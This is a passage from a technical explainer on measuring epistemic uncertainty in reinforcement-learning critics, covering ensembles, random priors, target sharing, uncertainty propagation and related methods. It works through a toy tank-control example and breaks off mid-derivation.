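Ian Osband and colleagues brought bootstrapping to deep Q-learning in 2016 with an algorithm called bootstrapped DQN. According to Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, its critics share the image-processing layers of one network and have separate output layers, called heads. Each stored transition carries a random mask z₁, …, z_K, and training minimises

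Σ z_k ( Q_k(s,a) − y_k )²

where y_k is the target for head k. A head with z_k = 0 doesn't learn from that transition. In the Atari experiments, the best results came from setting every mask to 1, so that the heads differed only in their starting weights. That was a test of scores in games, where the agent can correct an overconfident estimate by trying the action.

Random prior functions, which Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed in 2018, deal with the accident that hasn't happened yet. Each critic becomes a sum,

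Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)

where p_k is a random network that stays fixed and f_k is the part that learns. Where data are plentiful, f_k learns to cancel p_k. Where there are none, f_k has no reason to do so, and the sum keeps the random differences between the priors.

A table shows how fast a prior loses its influence. Suppose training minimises the squared error over n tries plus a penalty λf_k², which keeps f_k small. If the average target is ȳ, the best estimate is

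Q_k = ( nȳ + λp_k ) / ( n + λ )

so the prior counts as much as λ extra tries. With λ = 1 and priors that have a standard deviation of 0.3, the priors alone give the critics a deviation of 0.10 for Boost, 0.03 for High and less than 0.001 for Low. Two tries without an accident no longer make the critics agree almost perfectly. The figure of 0.3 is the designer's guess about how costly an untested action might be. If it is much too small, the prior hardly helps, and if it is much too large, the agent avoids actions for a long time after the data show they are safe.

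### Reading the ensemble

The tank's operator now trains five neural cost critics with separate starting weights and resampled data, but no priors. Their estimates for the state "warm" replace the earlier cost estimates:

| Action | Visits | Five cost estimates | Mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| High | 9 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.30, 0.08, 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.087 |
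| Boost | 2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Drain | 400 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.099 |

Disagreement and visit counts lead to the same conclusion for Low and High but conflict for Boost and Drain. The critics agree about Boost as closely as they do about Low, even though the agent has tried Boost only twice. Neither try overheated the tank, and the five networks generalise from the data on Low in much the same way. Drain has the largest disagreement despite its 400 visits. The agent may rarely have seen the nearly empty tank that follows, or some of the critics may have trained badly, and the deviation doesn't show which.

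The agent also needs a rule for combining the five cost estimates into one. Common rules are to add a multiple of their deviation to their mean, take the highest estimate, or take a quantile such as the second-highest. For rewards, the cautious versions subtract the deviation from the mean or take a low estimate.

| Action | Mean | Mean plus one deviation | Highest | Second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
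| Low | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Boost | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Drain | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With a cost limit of 0.2, all four actions pass on their mean estimates. High and Drain fail if the agent adds one standard deviation to the mean or uses the highest estimate, but both pass on the second-highest, Drain only narrowly. Using a quantile such as the second-highest protects the agent from one badly trained critic, but it also ignores a critic that is alone in correctly predicting a high cost. Boost passes under every rule because its five estimates are similar, and no rule for combining them can reveal an error they share.

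Taking the extreme estimate looks like a rule with nothing to tune, but the number of critics determines how cautious it is. Suppose the K estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For two critics,

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

The difference Q₁ − Q₂ has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so its absolute value averages 2σ/√π. The expected minimum is therefore μ − σ/√π, or 0.56 deviations below the mean. For larger ensembles, numerical integration gives:

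| Critics K | Expected minimum, in deviations below the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The expected maximum lies as far above the mean as the expected minimum lies below it. Going from two critics to ten to estimate the uncertainty better also makes the agent nearly three times as pessimistic. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) justify taking the minimum with a common approximation, which gives slightly higher figures of 0.60, 1.19 and 1.56.

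Using the mean and deviation separates the two choices, since the designer can train more critics to measure the deviation better and set the multiple independently. Small ensembles measure the deviation poorly. With five normally distributed estimates, the measured deviation is 16% too small on average and typically varies by about a third from one ensemble to another. With 64, the figures are about 1% and 9%. A threshold of exactly 0.05 for the deviation would therefore mean little with five critics, but the gap between 0.006 and 0.087 in the tank is far too large to be explained by this error.

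For exploration, the agent can add the deviation to the reward estimate, as it can add a count bonus. Chen and colleagues tested this rule in 2017 with ten heads, adding only 0.1 times the deviation. Over 49 Atari games, with two runs of 40 million frames per game, it got the highest score in 30. In the other games, the highest score came from Double DQN, bootstrapped DQN or a version in which the heads voted for an action. They also compared their two methods with published scores for the pseudo-count method of Bellemare and colleagues, which had used 200 million frames. Adding the deviation was best in 28 games, voting in 10 and pseudo-counts in 10. But the pseudo-count agent used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure. In the five games with rare rewards, where exploration matters most, adding the deviation and voting were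 each best in two.

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still uses optimism, training simulated robots while a second agent pushes them off balance. It estimates the Q-value as the critics' mean plus a multiple of their deviation, and the multiple starts at 1 and decays exponentially almost to zero. On a hopping task, the decaying multiple produced more robust policies than either a plain mean or a constant multiple of 1. According to a theorem in the paper, the combined estimate converges to the true value if each critic is right on average. The proof treats the error of the critics' mean as zero, but the mean of K independent critics still has an error of about σ/√K, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

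### Shared and independent targets

Critics learn from targets that contain estimates of the next step, and the designer has to decide whose estimates to use. With independent targets, each critic uses its own:

y_k = r + γ Q_k(s′,π(s′))

With a shared target, all the critics learn towards the same number. It is often a pessimistic one, such as the minimum or

y = r + γ [ m(s′,π(s′)) − u(s′,π(s′)) ]

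*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that the shared pessimistic target can raise an estimate that it ought to lower. The shared target seems safer because it reduces overestimation at every step, and it became popular after TD3 (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) used the minimum of two critics.

For example, suppose all rewards are zero and the critics are linear. The data contain an action A, which leads to a situation F that the data don't cover. The critics' estimates for F are still their random starting values, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent now considers a new action N, whose features are close to −0.5 times A's. Each critic's estimate for N is therefore −0.5 times its estimate for A, plus a random part with standard deviation 0.1.

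The shared pessimistic target for A is 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9, and every critic learns that value. The estimates for N therefore average −0.5 × −0.9 = +0.45, with a deviation of 0.1. Subtracting one deviation at decision time leaves +0.35. Without pessimism the estimate would have been 0, so pessimism about F has raised the estimate for N.

With independent targets, each critic uses its own random value for F. The estimates for A then have a deviation of 0.9, and those for N have mean 0 and a deviation of √(0.45² + 0.1²) = 0.46. The table adds two other possible targets:

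| Target for A | Mean for N | Disagreement for N | Mean minus one deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each critic's own estimate | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| Shared mean | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Shared mean minus one deviation | 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.35 |
| Own estimate minus one deviation | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.01 |

Bai and colleagues use the kind of target in the last row. It preserves the disagreement, but in this example the shared penalty still shifts the mean in the wrong direction and almost cancels the caution. For cost critics the signs reverse, so a pessimistic target adds a deviation, and N's estimated cost would be 0.35 lower than without pessimism.

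Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general result for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training follows linear equations. Let the matrix C describe how much a higher target for each recorded action changes the estimate for each next action. Let e be the part of a critic's random starting output that fitting the data doesn't remove. After many rounds of training, the amount that pessimism subtracts from the estimates is

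independent: √( E[ (Be)² ] )
shared: B √( E[ e² ] )

where B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The independent penalty can't be negative, because it is the root of an average square. The shared penalty can be, because C may contain negative entries, as it does for N and A. Independence guarantees only that the cautious estimate is no higher than the critics' average. That average can itself be too high.

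The proof also shows that with shared targets, the critics' disagreement stays at √(E[e²]) however many rounds of training follow. This result matters more for spotting bad estimates, because the disagreement then measures only how poorly the data determine the estimate for the current action, not the uncertainty about later steps. In the example, the disagreement about N is 0.10 with either shared target and 0.46 with independent targets, though the uncertainty about F is the same in every case.

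To check that the bonus isn't peculiar to infinite networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random tasks with linear critics. Each task had only 25 recorded transitions, with 30 numbers each for the state and the action. After they excluded tasks in which training could diverge, 221 had a bonus for at least one action. Having so little data makes extrapolation likely, so the 221 in 1,000 shows that the effect is easy to produce but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

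A second test used 64 critics, trained on movement along a line from −1 to 1 with no data between −0.33 and 0.33. The policy always moved right, towards a reward near the end. Critics with independent targets disagreed widely to the left of the gap, where the policy still had to cross it, and much less to the right, as a good measure of uncertainty should. The shared pessimistic targets gave similar lower estimates in this task, so they don't always fail.

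The differences were larger on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation, and varied only the targets, a two-line change in the code. On simple walking and running tasks with four critics, sharing the mean minus one standard deviation did worse than a single critic. Sharing the minimum did as well as independent targets with four critics, but with 64 its scores fell sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. This may be partly because the minimum becomes more pessimistic as critics are added. For normally distributed estimates, it lies about 1.0 standard deviation below the mean with four critics and 2.3 with 64. In mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of different recorded routes, both kinds of shared target failed completely and independent targets beat the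 best earlier method.

Shared targets have remained common since then. Wu and colleagues use one, as do Soffair and Katz (2026) in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* and Chenreddy and Delage (2026) in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. All three report good scores, which is compatible with the results from 2022, because a shared target can stabilise learning even if it makes the critics' disagreement a poor measure of uncertainty. Chenreddy and Delage warn that without some form of regularisation, their training objective even allows all the estimates to collapse to a single value. An agent can avoid this conflict by training one set of critics to improve the policy and a separate set, with independent targets, to judge its actions, though this takes more computation.

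### How many critics, and how different

The benefit of a large ensemble depends on the task. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 critics made no noticeable difference on the walking and running tasks, whose recorded behaviour is repetitive. In the two versions of the largest maze, it raised average scores from 46.8 to 72.6 and from 58.2 to 71.4. The best settings for these mazes subtracted eight standard deviations in most cases and four in one. Two or three would be plenty if the standard deviation were a well-calibrated error bar, so the critics evidently disagreed much less than they should have.

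Sixty-four separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of one network. A single network with 64 heads trained at 88% of the speed of one with a single head, but heads that share most of their layers make mostly the same mistakes. This design and two others meant to save computation failed in the mazes with most settings.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep the low cost with a design in which every critic has its own version of each layer. All the critics share a weight matrix W, and critic k multiplies it entry by entry with a matrix made from two short vectors of its own:

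W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ)

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each critic adds 512. Ten critics therefore need about 71,000 weights per layer, instead of the 655,000 that ten separate critics would need. Over 15 D4RL datasets the method averaged 83.6 points, compared with 74.4 for the method of Bai and colleagues, and an epoch of training took 18 seconds instead of 103. But all 15 datasets came from the walking and running tasks. One of the efficient designs in the 2022 experiments used the same kind of multiplication, and it did well on those tasks but failed in the mazes.

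Another approach is to force the critics apart. In 2021 Gaon An and colleagues introduced EDAC, which, as Chenreddy and Delage describe it, penalises critics whose Q-values change in the same direction when the action changes. For a small change δ in the action,

Q_k(s, a+δ) ≈ Q_k(s,a) + δ · ∇Q_k(s,a)

where ∇Q_k is the gradient with respect to the action. If all the gradients are equal, critics that agree on a recorded action also agree on the actions near it, whether or not the agent has ever tried them. Pushing the gradients apart makes the disagreement grow as soon as the action moves away from the data, so a smaller ensemble is enough. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, EDAC with ten critics scored 103.6 on one hopping dataset, the best result of any method, but 57.8 with a standard deviation of 55.7 on a dataset of expert walking. A safety check would face a further problem.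 The strength of the penalty, which the designer chooses, now partly determines the size of the disagreement, so any threshold has to be set again whenever the penalty changes.

Diversity can also harm learning. Zhixuan Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that when the members of a diverse ensemble take turns controlling an agent and share the resulting data, each member can end up worse than an agent trained alone. They attributed this to each member generating only a small share of the data and learning inefficiently from the rest, which is off-policy. An ensemble that only evaluates the actions of a single policy avoids this problem, because its members don't control the agent.

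Work in 2026 has concentrated on making better use of the estimates an ensemble already provides. Soffair and Katz subtract a multiple α of the deviation from the minimum and use the result as the shared target:

y = r + γ [ min Q_k − αu ]

Soffair and Katz added this penalty to TD3 and SAC, two standard algorithms with two critics each. The minimum of two estimates is exactly one standard deviation below their mean (with the 1/K formula for u), so the new target is 1 + α standard deviations below the mean. On six simulated robots, α = 0.2 raised average scores by 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC. The gain over TD3 came from three of the six robots, and mostly from one on which plain TD3's scores varied so much that their standard deviation exceeded their mean. The method also reduced disagreement during training, which Soffair and Katz take as evidence that it works as intended. But a penalty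 on disagreement may well reduce it without making the estimates more accurate, and they didn't compare the estimates with true returns.

Chenreddy and Delage address another weakness of the minimum, that it treats each action separately. Suppose the tank's policy picks High or Drain with equal probability. The highest cost estimate is 0.30 for each action, so the policy's worst case appears to be 0.30. But the estimate for High comes from the third critic and the one for Drain from the second, and no critic gives both actions a cost that high. Averaging each critic's estimates for the two actions gives 0.035, 0.21, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.115, so the worst case according to any single critic is 0.21.

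Their method can use that figure, or it can fit an ellipsoid around the critics' estimates and take the worst point inside it. For a policy with action probabilities π, the worst reward in the ellipsoid is

π·μ − ρ √( πᵀΣπ )

where μ holds the mean estimates, Σ is their covariance matrix across the critics and ρ is the ellipsoid's radius. For cost critics, the minus sign becomes a plus. In the tank, the critics who give High a large cost tend not to be those who do so for Drain, so the policy's deviation is 0.063, below the 0.087 and 0.099 of the separate actions.

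The improvement was largest where data were scarce. On a simulated lunar landing with 1,000 recorded steps, the ensemble minimum scored 69 and an ellipsoid covering 90% of the critics scored 97. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98 and 104. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 76 and 79 with the smallest dataset, and the gap vanished with the largest. The 90% ellipsoid did better than one covering all the critics, probably because it left out the outliers. A single network that imitates an ensemble did about as well. These gains don't extend to a controller that checks one proposed action at a time, because with only one action there is no covariance to use and the ellipsoid reduces to the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

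### Separating ignorance from noise

Disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but random outcomes can also cause it. If each critic updates its estimate with a constant step size α, and the critics draw different tries from the stored data, each estimate keeps fluctuating with variance αv/(2 − α), where v is the variance of a single outcome. An action with a 10% risk of overheating has v = 0.09, so with α = 0.1 the critics' estimates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.07 after a million tries. This can cause false alarms in noisy tasks. Using smaller steps or averaging over many updates reduces the effect.

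An ensemble of distributional critics measures noise in the return separately from disagreement between the critics. An ordinary critic estimates the average return (the discounted sum of future rewards or costs), while a distributional critic estimates how the return varies between attempts, usually as a list of quantiles. The spread within one critic's list represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the critics' lists represent epistemic uncertainty. One distributional critic isn't enough because the spread of its distribution can contain both kinds of uncertainty early in training, as Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) point out in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*.

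The variance of a return Z splits into two parts:

total variance = average over critics of Var(Z) + variance across critics of E[Z]

The first part is the noise that the critics predict, and the second is the square of their disagreement. In the tank example, if all the cost comes from immediate overheating, a critic that estimates a cost of q predicts an accident with probability q and therefore a variance of q(1 − q).

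| Action | Noise, as a standard deviation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| High | 0.34 | 0.087 |

The outcomes of Low and High are almost equally random, but the critics disagree about 14 times as much over High as over Low. A controller that relied on the randomness of outcomes would treat the two almost alike.

Kanazawa and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty slightly differently. They compute the variance across critics for each of the N quantiles and take the average:

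(1/N) Σᵢ Var_k[ Q_{k,i}(s,a) ]

This quantity is never smaller than the variance of the critics' means. It is larger when the critics predict the same average return but differ on how bad a rare outcome could be. That makes it useful when the agent has to limit rare accidents as well as average cost.

Kanazawa and colleagues' agent seeks out epistemic uncertainty during training and can avoid aleatoric risk at the same time. On a simulated hopping robot it scored 1,742, compared with 1,111 for the standard algorithm it extends. On a power-grid task it learned faster at first but had fallen behind after 15,000 steps, scoring −45.8 against the standard algorithm's −27.1. Kanazawa and colleagues judged the policies similar by the end of training. The number of critics had no consistent effect. Three did better than two on the hopping robot. In a task that required searching a cube, three did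 better than either two or ten, and Kanazawa and colleagues could not explain why.

They also suggest using high epistemic uncertainty as a warning after deployment, when an agent meets a situation unlike those in its training. Their experiments measured scores, so they don't show how often such a warning would be right. The design also limits what the warning could detect, because all the critics learn towards the same average target. If the agent has often taken an action that leads to a state it knows little about, the critics will agree on that action, and the warning will come only once the agent has reached that state.

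## Carrying uncertainty over future steps

The five cost critics' estimates vary more for Drain than for any other action, although its 400 visits give it a width of only 0.05. Both signals can be correct, because the visit count does not reflect what the policy does afterwards.

Suppose most of those 400 visits came from an older policy, which switched the heater to Low once the tank was nearly empty. The current policy would choose High there, but the agent has tried High with the tank nearly empty only 4 times. It has plenty of data showing that Drain empties the tank, but hardly any on what its next action will do. Such gaps are common in off-policy learning. A controller that checks only the count for the current step would not detect this gap until it had drained the tank, when it may have fewer safe actions left.

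### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Critics that train towards their own targets carry their disagreement back from later steps automatically. Counts need an explicit rule. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived one for a fixed policy:

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² E[ u(s′,a′) ]

Here u bounds the variance of the Q-value given the data so far. The local variance ν is the part from the current step, and E averages over the next state s′ and the policy's next action a′. The equation has the same form as the one for Q-values, with ν in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ, so an agent can solve it with the same learning methods.

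For Drain, let the local variance be 1/n, and suppose the operator takes over after the next action, so that no later step adds uncertainty. High in the nearly empty tank then has u = 1/4, and Drain has

u = 1/400 + 0.9² × 1/4 = 0.0025 + 0.2025 = 0.205

The width is √0.205 = 0.45, nine times the width from the local count. Almost 99% of the variance comes from the next action, so another 400 tries of Drain alone would leave the width at 0.45. But twelve more tries of High in the nearly empty tank would halve it to 0.23.

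A local variance of 1/n corresponds to single outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. If the only outcome that matters is whether the tank overheats, the standard deviation is at most 0.5. Using 0.5 halves the width from 0.45 to about 0.22, which is still more than the cost limit of 0.2.

The discount factor for variance is γ² because multiplying a quantity by γ (say, 0.9) multiplies its variance by γ² (0.81). *Mind Dreamer* (2026) still uses the argument that if the errors at different steps are independent, the variance of their discounted sum is the sum of their variances, each discounted by γ² per step.

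Adding widths instead of variances exaggerates the uncertainty of long routes. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between one random reward and a chain of H smaller ones. The chain's rewards have the same total variance as the single reward, so after n tries of each, both values are equally uncertain. But an agent that adds a bonus proportional to the width at every step gives the chain a bonus √H times too large. With H = 10, the two bonuses become equal only when the agent has tried the chain ten times as often as the single reward. In a simulation where the single reward was better, an agent that added variances learned this much faster than one that added widths.

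Uncertainty propagation is older than this equation. *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014) covers a full-matrix method for small discrete problems and a diagonal approximation that needs less computation.

### Why the solution is an upper bound

The derivation is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior over the mean rewards and the transition probabilities, and the data turn it into a posterior. Each draw of rewards μ̂ and probabilities P̂ from the posterior gives one possible set of Q-values:

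Q̂(s,a) = μ̂(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) P̂(s′|s,a) Q̂(s′,a′)

O'Donoghue and colleagues work without a discount, in episodes of fixed length. They assume that mean rewards lie in a known range, so that no Q-value exceeds some Qmax in size, and that an episode never returns to a state it has left. The second assumption makes the next Q-value independent of the reward and transition at the present step. The variance of Q̂ is then bounded in three steps:

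1. The variance of the reward and the variance of the sum over next steps add up, because the two are independent.
2. The policy's probabilities times the average transition probabilities sum to 1, so they form a weighted average. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality), which allows a separate bound for each next state and action.
3. The error in each product P̂Q̂ splits into a part from P̂ and a part from Q̂, and the cross term averages to zero. The part from P̂ is at most Qmax² times the variance of P̂.

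The result is an inequality, Var Q̂(s,a) ≤ ν(s,a) + E[Var Q̂(s′,a′)], with

ν = Var μ̂ + Qmax² Σ Var P̂ / E[P̂]

Replacing the inequality sign with an equals sign defines u. Both u and the true variance are zero after the last step of the episode, so by backward induction, u is at least as large as the variance at every step.

With suitable priors, ν is at most (σ² + Qmax²S′)/n, where σ² is the variance of a single reward and S′ is the number of states that can follow. This bound justifies dividing a constant by n, but the constant can be very large. With Q-values up to 10 and four possible next states, it exceeds 400, so the local variance would still be above 1 after Drain's 400 visits. The constant of 1 in the tank example is reasonable only because Drain always leads to the same state.

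### The 2023 correction

Jensen's inequality in the second step makes the bound loose when the next state is random. Suppose Drain leads to the rarely tried action only 10% of the time, and otherwise to one with 400 visits. The equation gives

u = 0.0025 + 0.81 × (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0025) = 0.0246

or a width of 0.16. But only a tenth of the poorly known estimate enters Drain's Q-value, and a tenth of an error has a hundredth of its variance. If the probabilities are known and the two later estimates are independent, the true variance is

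0.0025 + 0.81 × (0.1² × 0.25 + 0.9² × 0.0025) = 0.0062

and the width is 0.08, half as large.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that removes this excess. For state values and known rewards, it is

Var_p̄[ V̄(s′) ] − E_p[ Var_p[ V_p(s′) ] ]

where p is one possible model of the task, V_p is the value function under that model, and p̄ and V̄ are averages over all the models that fit the data. The first variance mixes ignorance with chance, and the second term subtracts the average contribution of chance. Luis and colleagues proved that with this local term the solution equals the posterior variance exactly, provided that transitions from different states are independent and episodes never return to a state.

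The corrected local term can be negative. In the Drain example it is −0.0159, and adding 0.0221 from the next step gives the correct value of 0.0062. In Luis and colleagues' own small example, the true variance is 15.7, but the tightest earlier bound, from 2020, gives 21.3, about 36% too high. The excess disappears when both the task and the policy are deterministic, so the original figure of 0.205 for Drain needs no correction.

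The method is model-based. The agent has to draw several possible models of the task from the posterior and solve each one, which the tank's model-free agent can't do. In two grid worlds that require long exploration, the method lost less reward while learning than the others compared, including the one using the earlier bound.

This exactness is lost with neural networks. In a longer paper, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) reported that the local variance from the earlier bound averaged only about 0.001 in many tasks, which made it hard to train a network on. They instead used the variance across an ensemble of critics as the local term. That variance already includes uncertainty about later steps, so propagating it counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If the critics disagree equally at every step and γ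 = 0.9, the propagated variance is 4.3 times their own and the width is about twice as large. The result is again an upper bound, which suits a cautious controller better than one that needs to distinguish poorly known actions from moderately known ones.

### When the bound fails

An overestimate makes a controller too cautious, but the equation can also underestimate the uncertainty. The tank often stays in "warm" for many steps, which violates the assumption that states never recur. Suppose an action keeps the tank warm forever and its mean reward has an uncertain value with variance v. The Q-value is ten times the mean reward, so its variance is 100v. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives a variance of only v/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3v, which makes the width 4.4 times too small. This happens because the agent makes the same error at every step, so the errors add up without cancelling.

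O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a task of limited length can meet the assumption if each time step has its own copy of every state. But each copy must then count only its own visits. If a state with 400 visits is split into ten copies, each has 40 visits on average, which raises their local variances tenfold. A controller that uses the pooled count of 400 at every step loses the guarantee.

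The neural-network version of the method doesn't meet the assumptions either, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call it a heuristic. It takes the local variance from the squared width φᵀA⁻¹φ in feature space and trains a second output of the Q-network to predict u. The agent then adds random noise scaled by √u to each Q-value and takes the action with the highest result. In 2017, after 200 million frames on each of 57 Atari games, the median score was 126% of a human expert's when the uncertainty updates spanned 150 steps, and 95% when they spanned one. Ordinary DQN reached 79%, and DQN with a bonus added to every reward reached 77%. The scores show that propagation helped exploration, but O'Donoghue and colleagues did not check whether u matched the actual errors.

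### Counts that include later steps

Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, propagate a count instead of a variance. Their agent learns a second table, the E-values, for an imaginary copy of the task in which every reward is zero. All the true values in this copy are zero, but the table starts at 1, so anything above zero reflects missing experience. After each step the agent updates

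E(s,a) ← (1 − α) E(s,a) + α γ_E E(s′,a′)

where γ_E is a separate discount. If γ_E is zero, every visit multiplies the entry by 1 − α. After n visits it equals (1 − α)ⁿ, and its logarithm to the base 1 − α is the ordinary count n. With a larger γ_E, the same logarithm gives a generalised count that also depends on what follows.

With α = 0.1 and γ_E = 0.9, High in the nearly empty tank has an E-value of 0.9⁴ after its four visits. Drain's starting value now has almost no effect, so its E-value settles at 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 0.9⁵. Drain's generalised count is therefore 5, even though the agent has taken it 400 times.

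That calculation uses the current policy's next action. Choshen and colleagues use the action the agent took, which ensures E-values fall when the agent repeats a route. In the tank, the older policy usually chose Low after Drain, so their update would give Drain a much higher generalised count and hide the gap. A safety check has to use the action the controller would take now instead.

Choshen and colleagues tested whether the generalised count tracks missing knowledge in a small task in which an agent has to cross a bridge. They compared each Q-value with its correct value during learning. Among state-action pairs with the same ordinary count, some Q-values were much further from correct than others. When they plotted the errors against the generalised count, all the pairs fell on a single curve. A reliability check needs a count that tracks error this way, though a five-step bridge with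 Q-values stored in a table is an easy case.

On the Atari game Freeway, an agent with an exploration bonus based on E-values converged in about 2 million steps, compared with 10 million for the published pseudo-count agent. However, no proof relates the generalised count to an error bar. The count also depends on the step size α, so changing α changes what a threshold of 50 generalised visits means.

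### One network in place of an ensemble

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, adapted random network distillation to include later steps. A network u still learns to reproduce a fixed random network g, but not from g's outputs directly. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes an artificial reward

r_g = g(s,a) − γ g(s′,a′)

with a′ from the policy under evaluation, and trains u towards the target r_g + γu(s′,a′). By construction, g is the correct Q-function for this reward. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u learns to match g. Otherwise a difference remains, and its square measures the uncertainty.

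Subtracting g(s,a) from the target shows how the difference propagates:

u(s,a) − g(s,a) → γ [ u(s′,a′) − g(s′,a′) ]

The difference at one step becomes γ times the difference at the next. In a table, this is the same update as for E-values, except that the entries start with random differences instead of 1. Ordinary random network distillation leaves out the next step's difference, so its error for Drain would be near zero after 400 visits, whatever came next.

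The method is "universal" because the networks also receive a description of the policy. One pair of networks can therefore estimate uncertainty for many policies, including ones that did not collect the data.

Zanger and colleagues proved that half the squared difference, averaged over the random starting weights, equals the variance of an ensemble of critics that differ only in their starting weights. The factor of a half is there because u and g both start at random. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained to convergence in infinitely small steps.

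This equality holds only on average, and a single difference gives a very noisy estimate. In the same limit, half the squared difference is less than a tenth of the true variance about a quarter of the time. Giving both networks M output heads and averaging half the squared difference over the heads reduces this noise. The averaged estimate has the same distribution as the variance measured from M + 1 separate critics, so 34 heads are as informative as 35 critics. However, the proof assumes that the heads are independent, and heads that share layers are not.

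Because of this equivalence, the method shares a weakness of such ensembles. It detects that the policy will take an untried action, but it can't be relied on to detect an action with too few tries. The artificial reward contains no noise, and the observed rewards and costs never enter it. Once training has fully converged, a single recorded try can therefore remove the difference at a state-action pair if nothing uncertain follows. In the two-step Drain example, four tries of High would give almost no uncertainty, whereas the count-based equation gave a width of 0.45.

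The main experiment required an agent to recognise tasks it could not do. In a grid world with four coloured doors, the agent had to reach the door of a given colour. It learned from recordings of an expert that systematically failed on certain combinations of task and layout, such as doors on the north wall. Before each task, the agent could reject some of the colours. A random rejection rule scored 3.39 on the largest grids, and rejection based on uncertainty gave:

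| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Average return, largest grids |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 6.72 |

The difference between the single network and the large ensemble is within the margin of error, but the single network needed far less computation. Random network distillation did worse than rejecting colours at random. The recordings contained most combinations of task and layout, so the starting situations looked familiar, and the gaps in the data appeared only further along the route.

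### DEVOTE: three failures in deep networks

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues examined why uncertainty estimates that work in small tasks often fail in deep networks. They identified three separate problems and combined fixes for them in an exploration algorithm called DEVOTE. It builds on random prior functions, which are fixed random networks that keep the critics' estimates different where data are lacking.

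The first problem appears even without later steps. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained networks on three tight clusters of points and examined the predictions in the gaps between them. A plain ensemble had low uncertainty in the gaps although its predictions there were wrong, and so did an ensemble with ordinary random networks as priors. These random networks were nearly straight lines over the whole range. A few clusters of data are enough to determine a straight line, so when the trained networks learned to cancel their priors at the clusters, they also cancelled them in the gaps.

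DEVOTE replaces these priors with sums of random waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The m frequencies ωᵢ come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and the phases bᵢ are uniformly random. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the prior varies. The prior's values at two inputs have a correlation of about 0.61 when the inputs are ℓ apart, but only about 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart, so data in one place hardly constrain the prior far away.

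Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed the middle third of one input's range from each of eight standard regression datasets and evaluated the uncertainty estimates with two measures. The AUROC is the probability that a badly predicted point from the gap gets a higher uncertainty than a point from the familiar range, where 0.5 is chance. The correlation measures how closely the uncertainty follows the size of the error.

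| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble, no priors | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Random waves, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The waves were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the plain bootstrapped ensemble was better at indicating how wrong a prediction was. This makes the waves more promising for flagging such inputs than for providing an error bar to add to a cost estimate.

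The second problem arises when critics with priors learn from their own later estimates. Since critic k's target contains its prior g_k at the next step and its prediction contains g_k at the present one, the trainable part effectively learns from the reward

r + γ g_k(s′,a′) − g_k(s,a)

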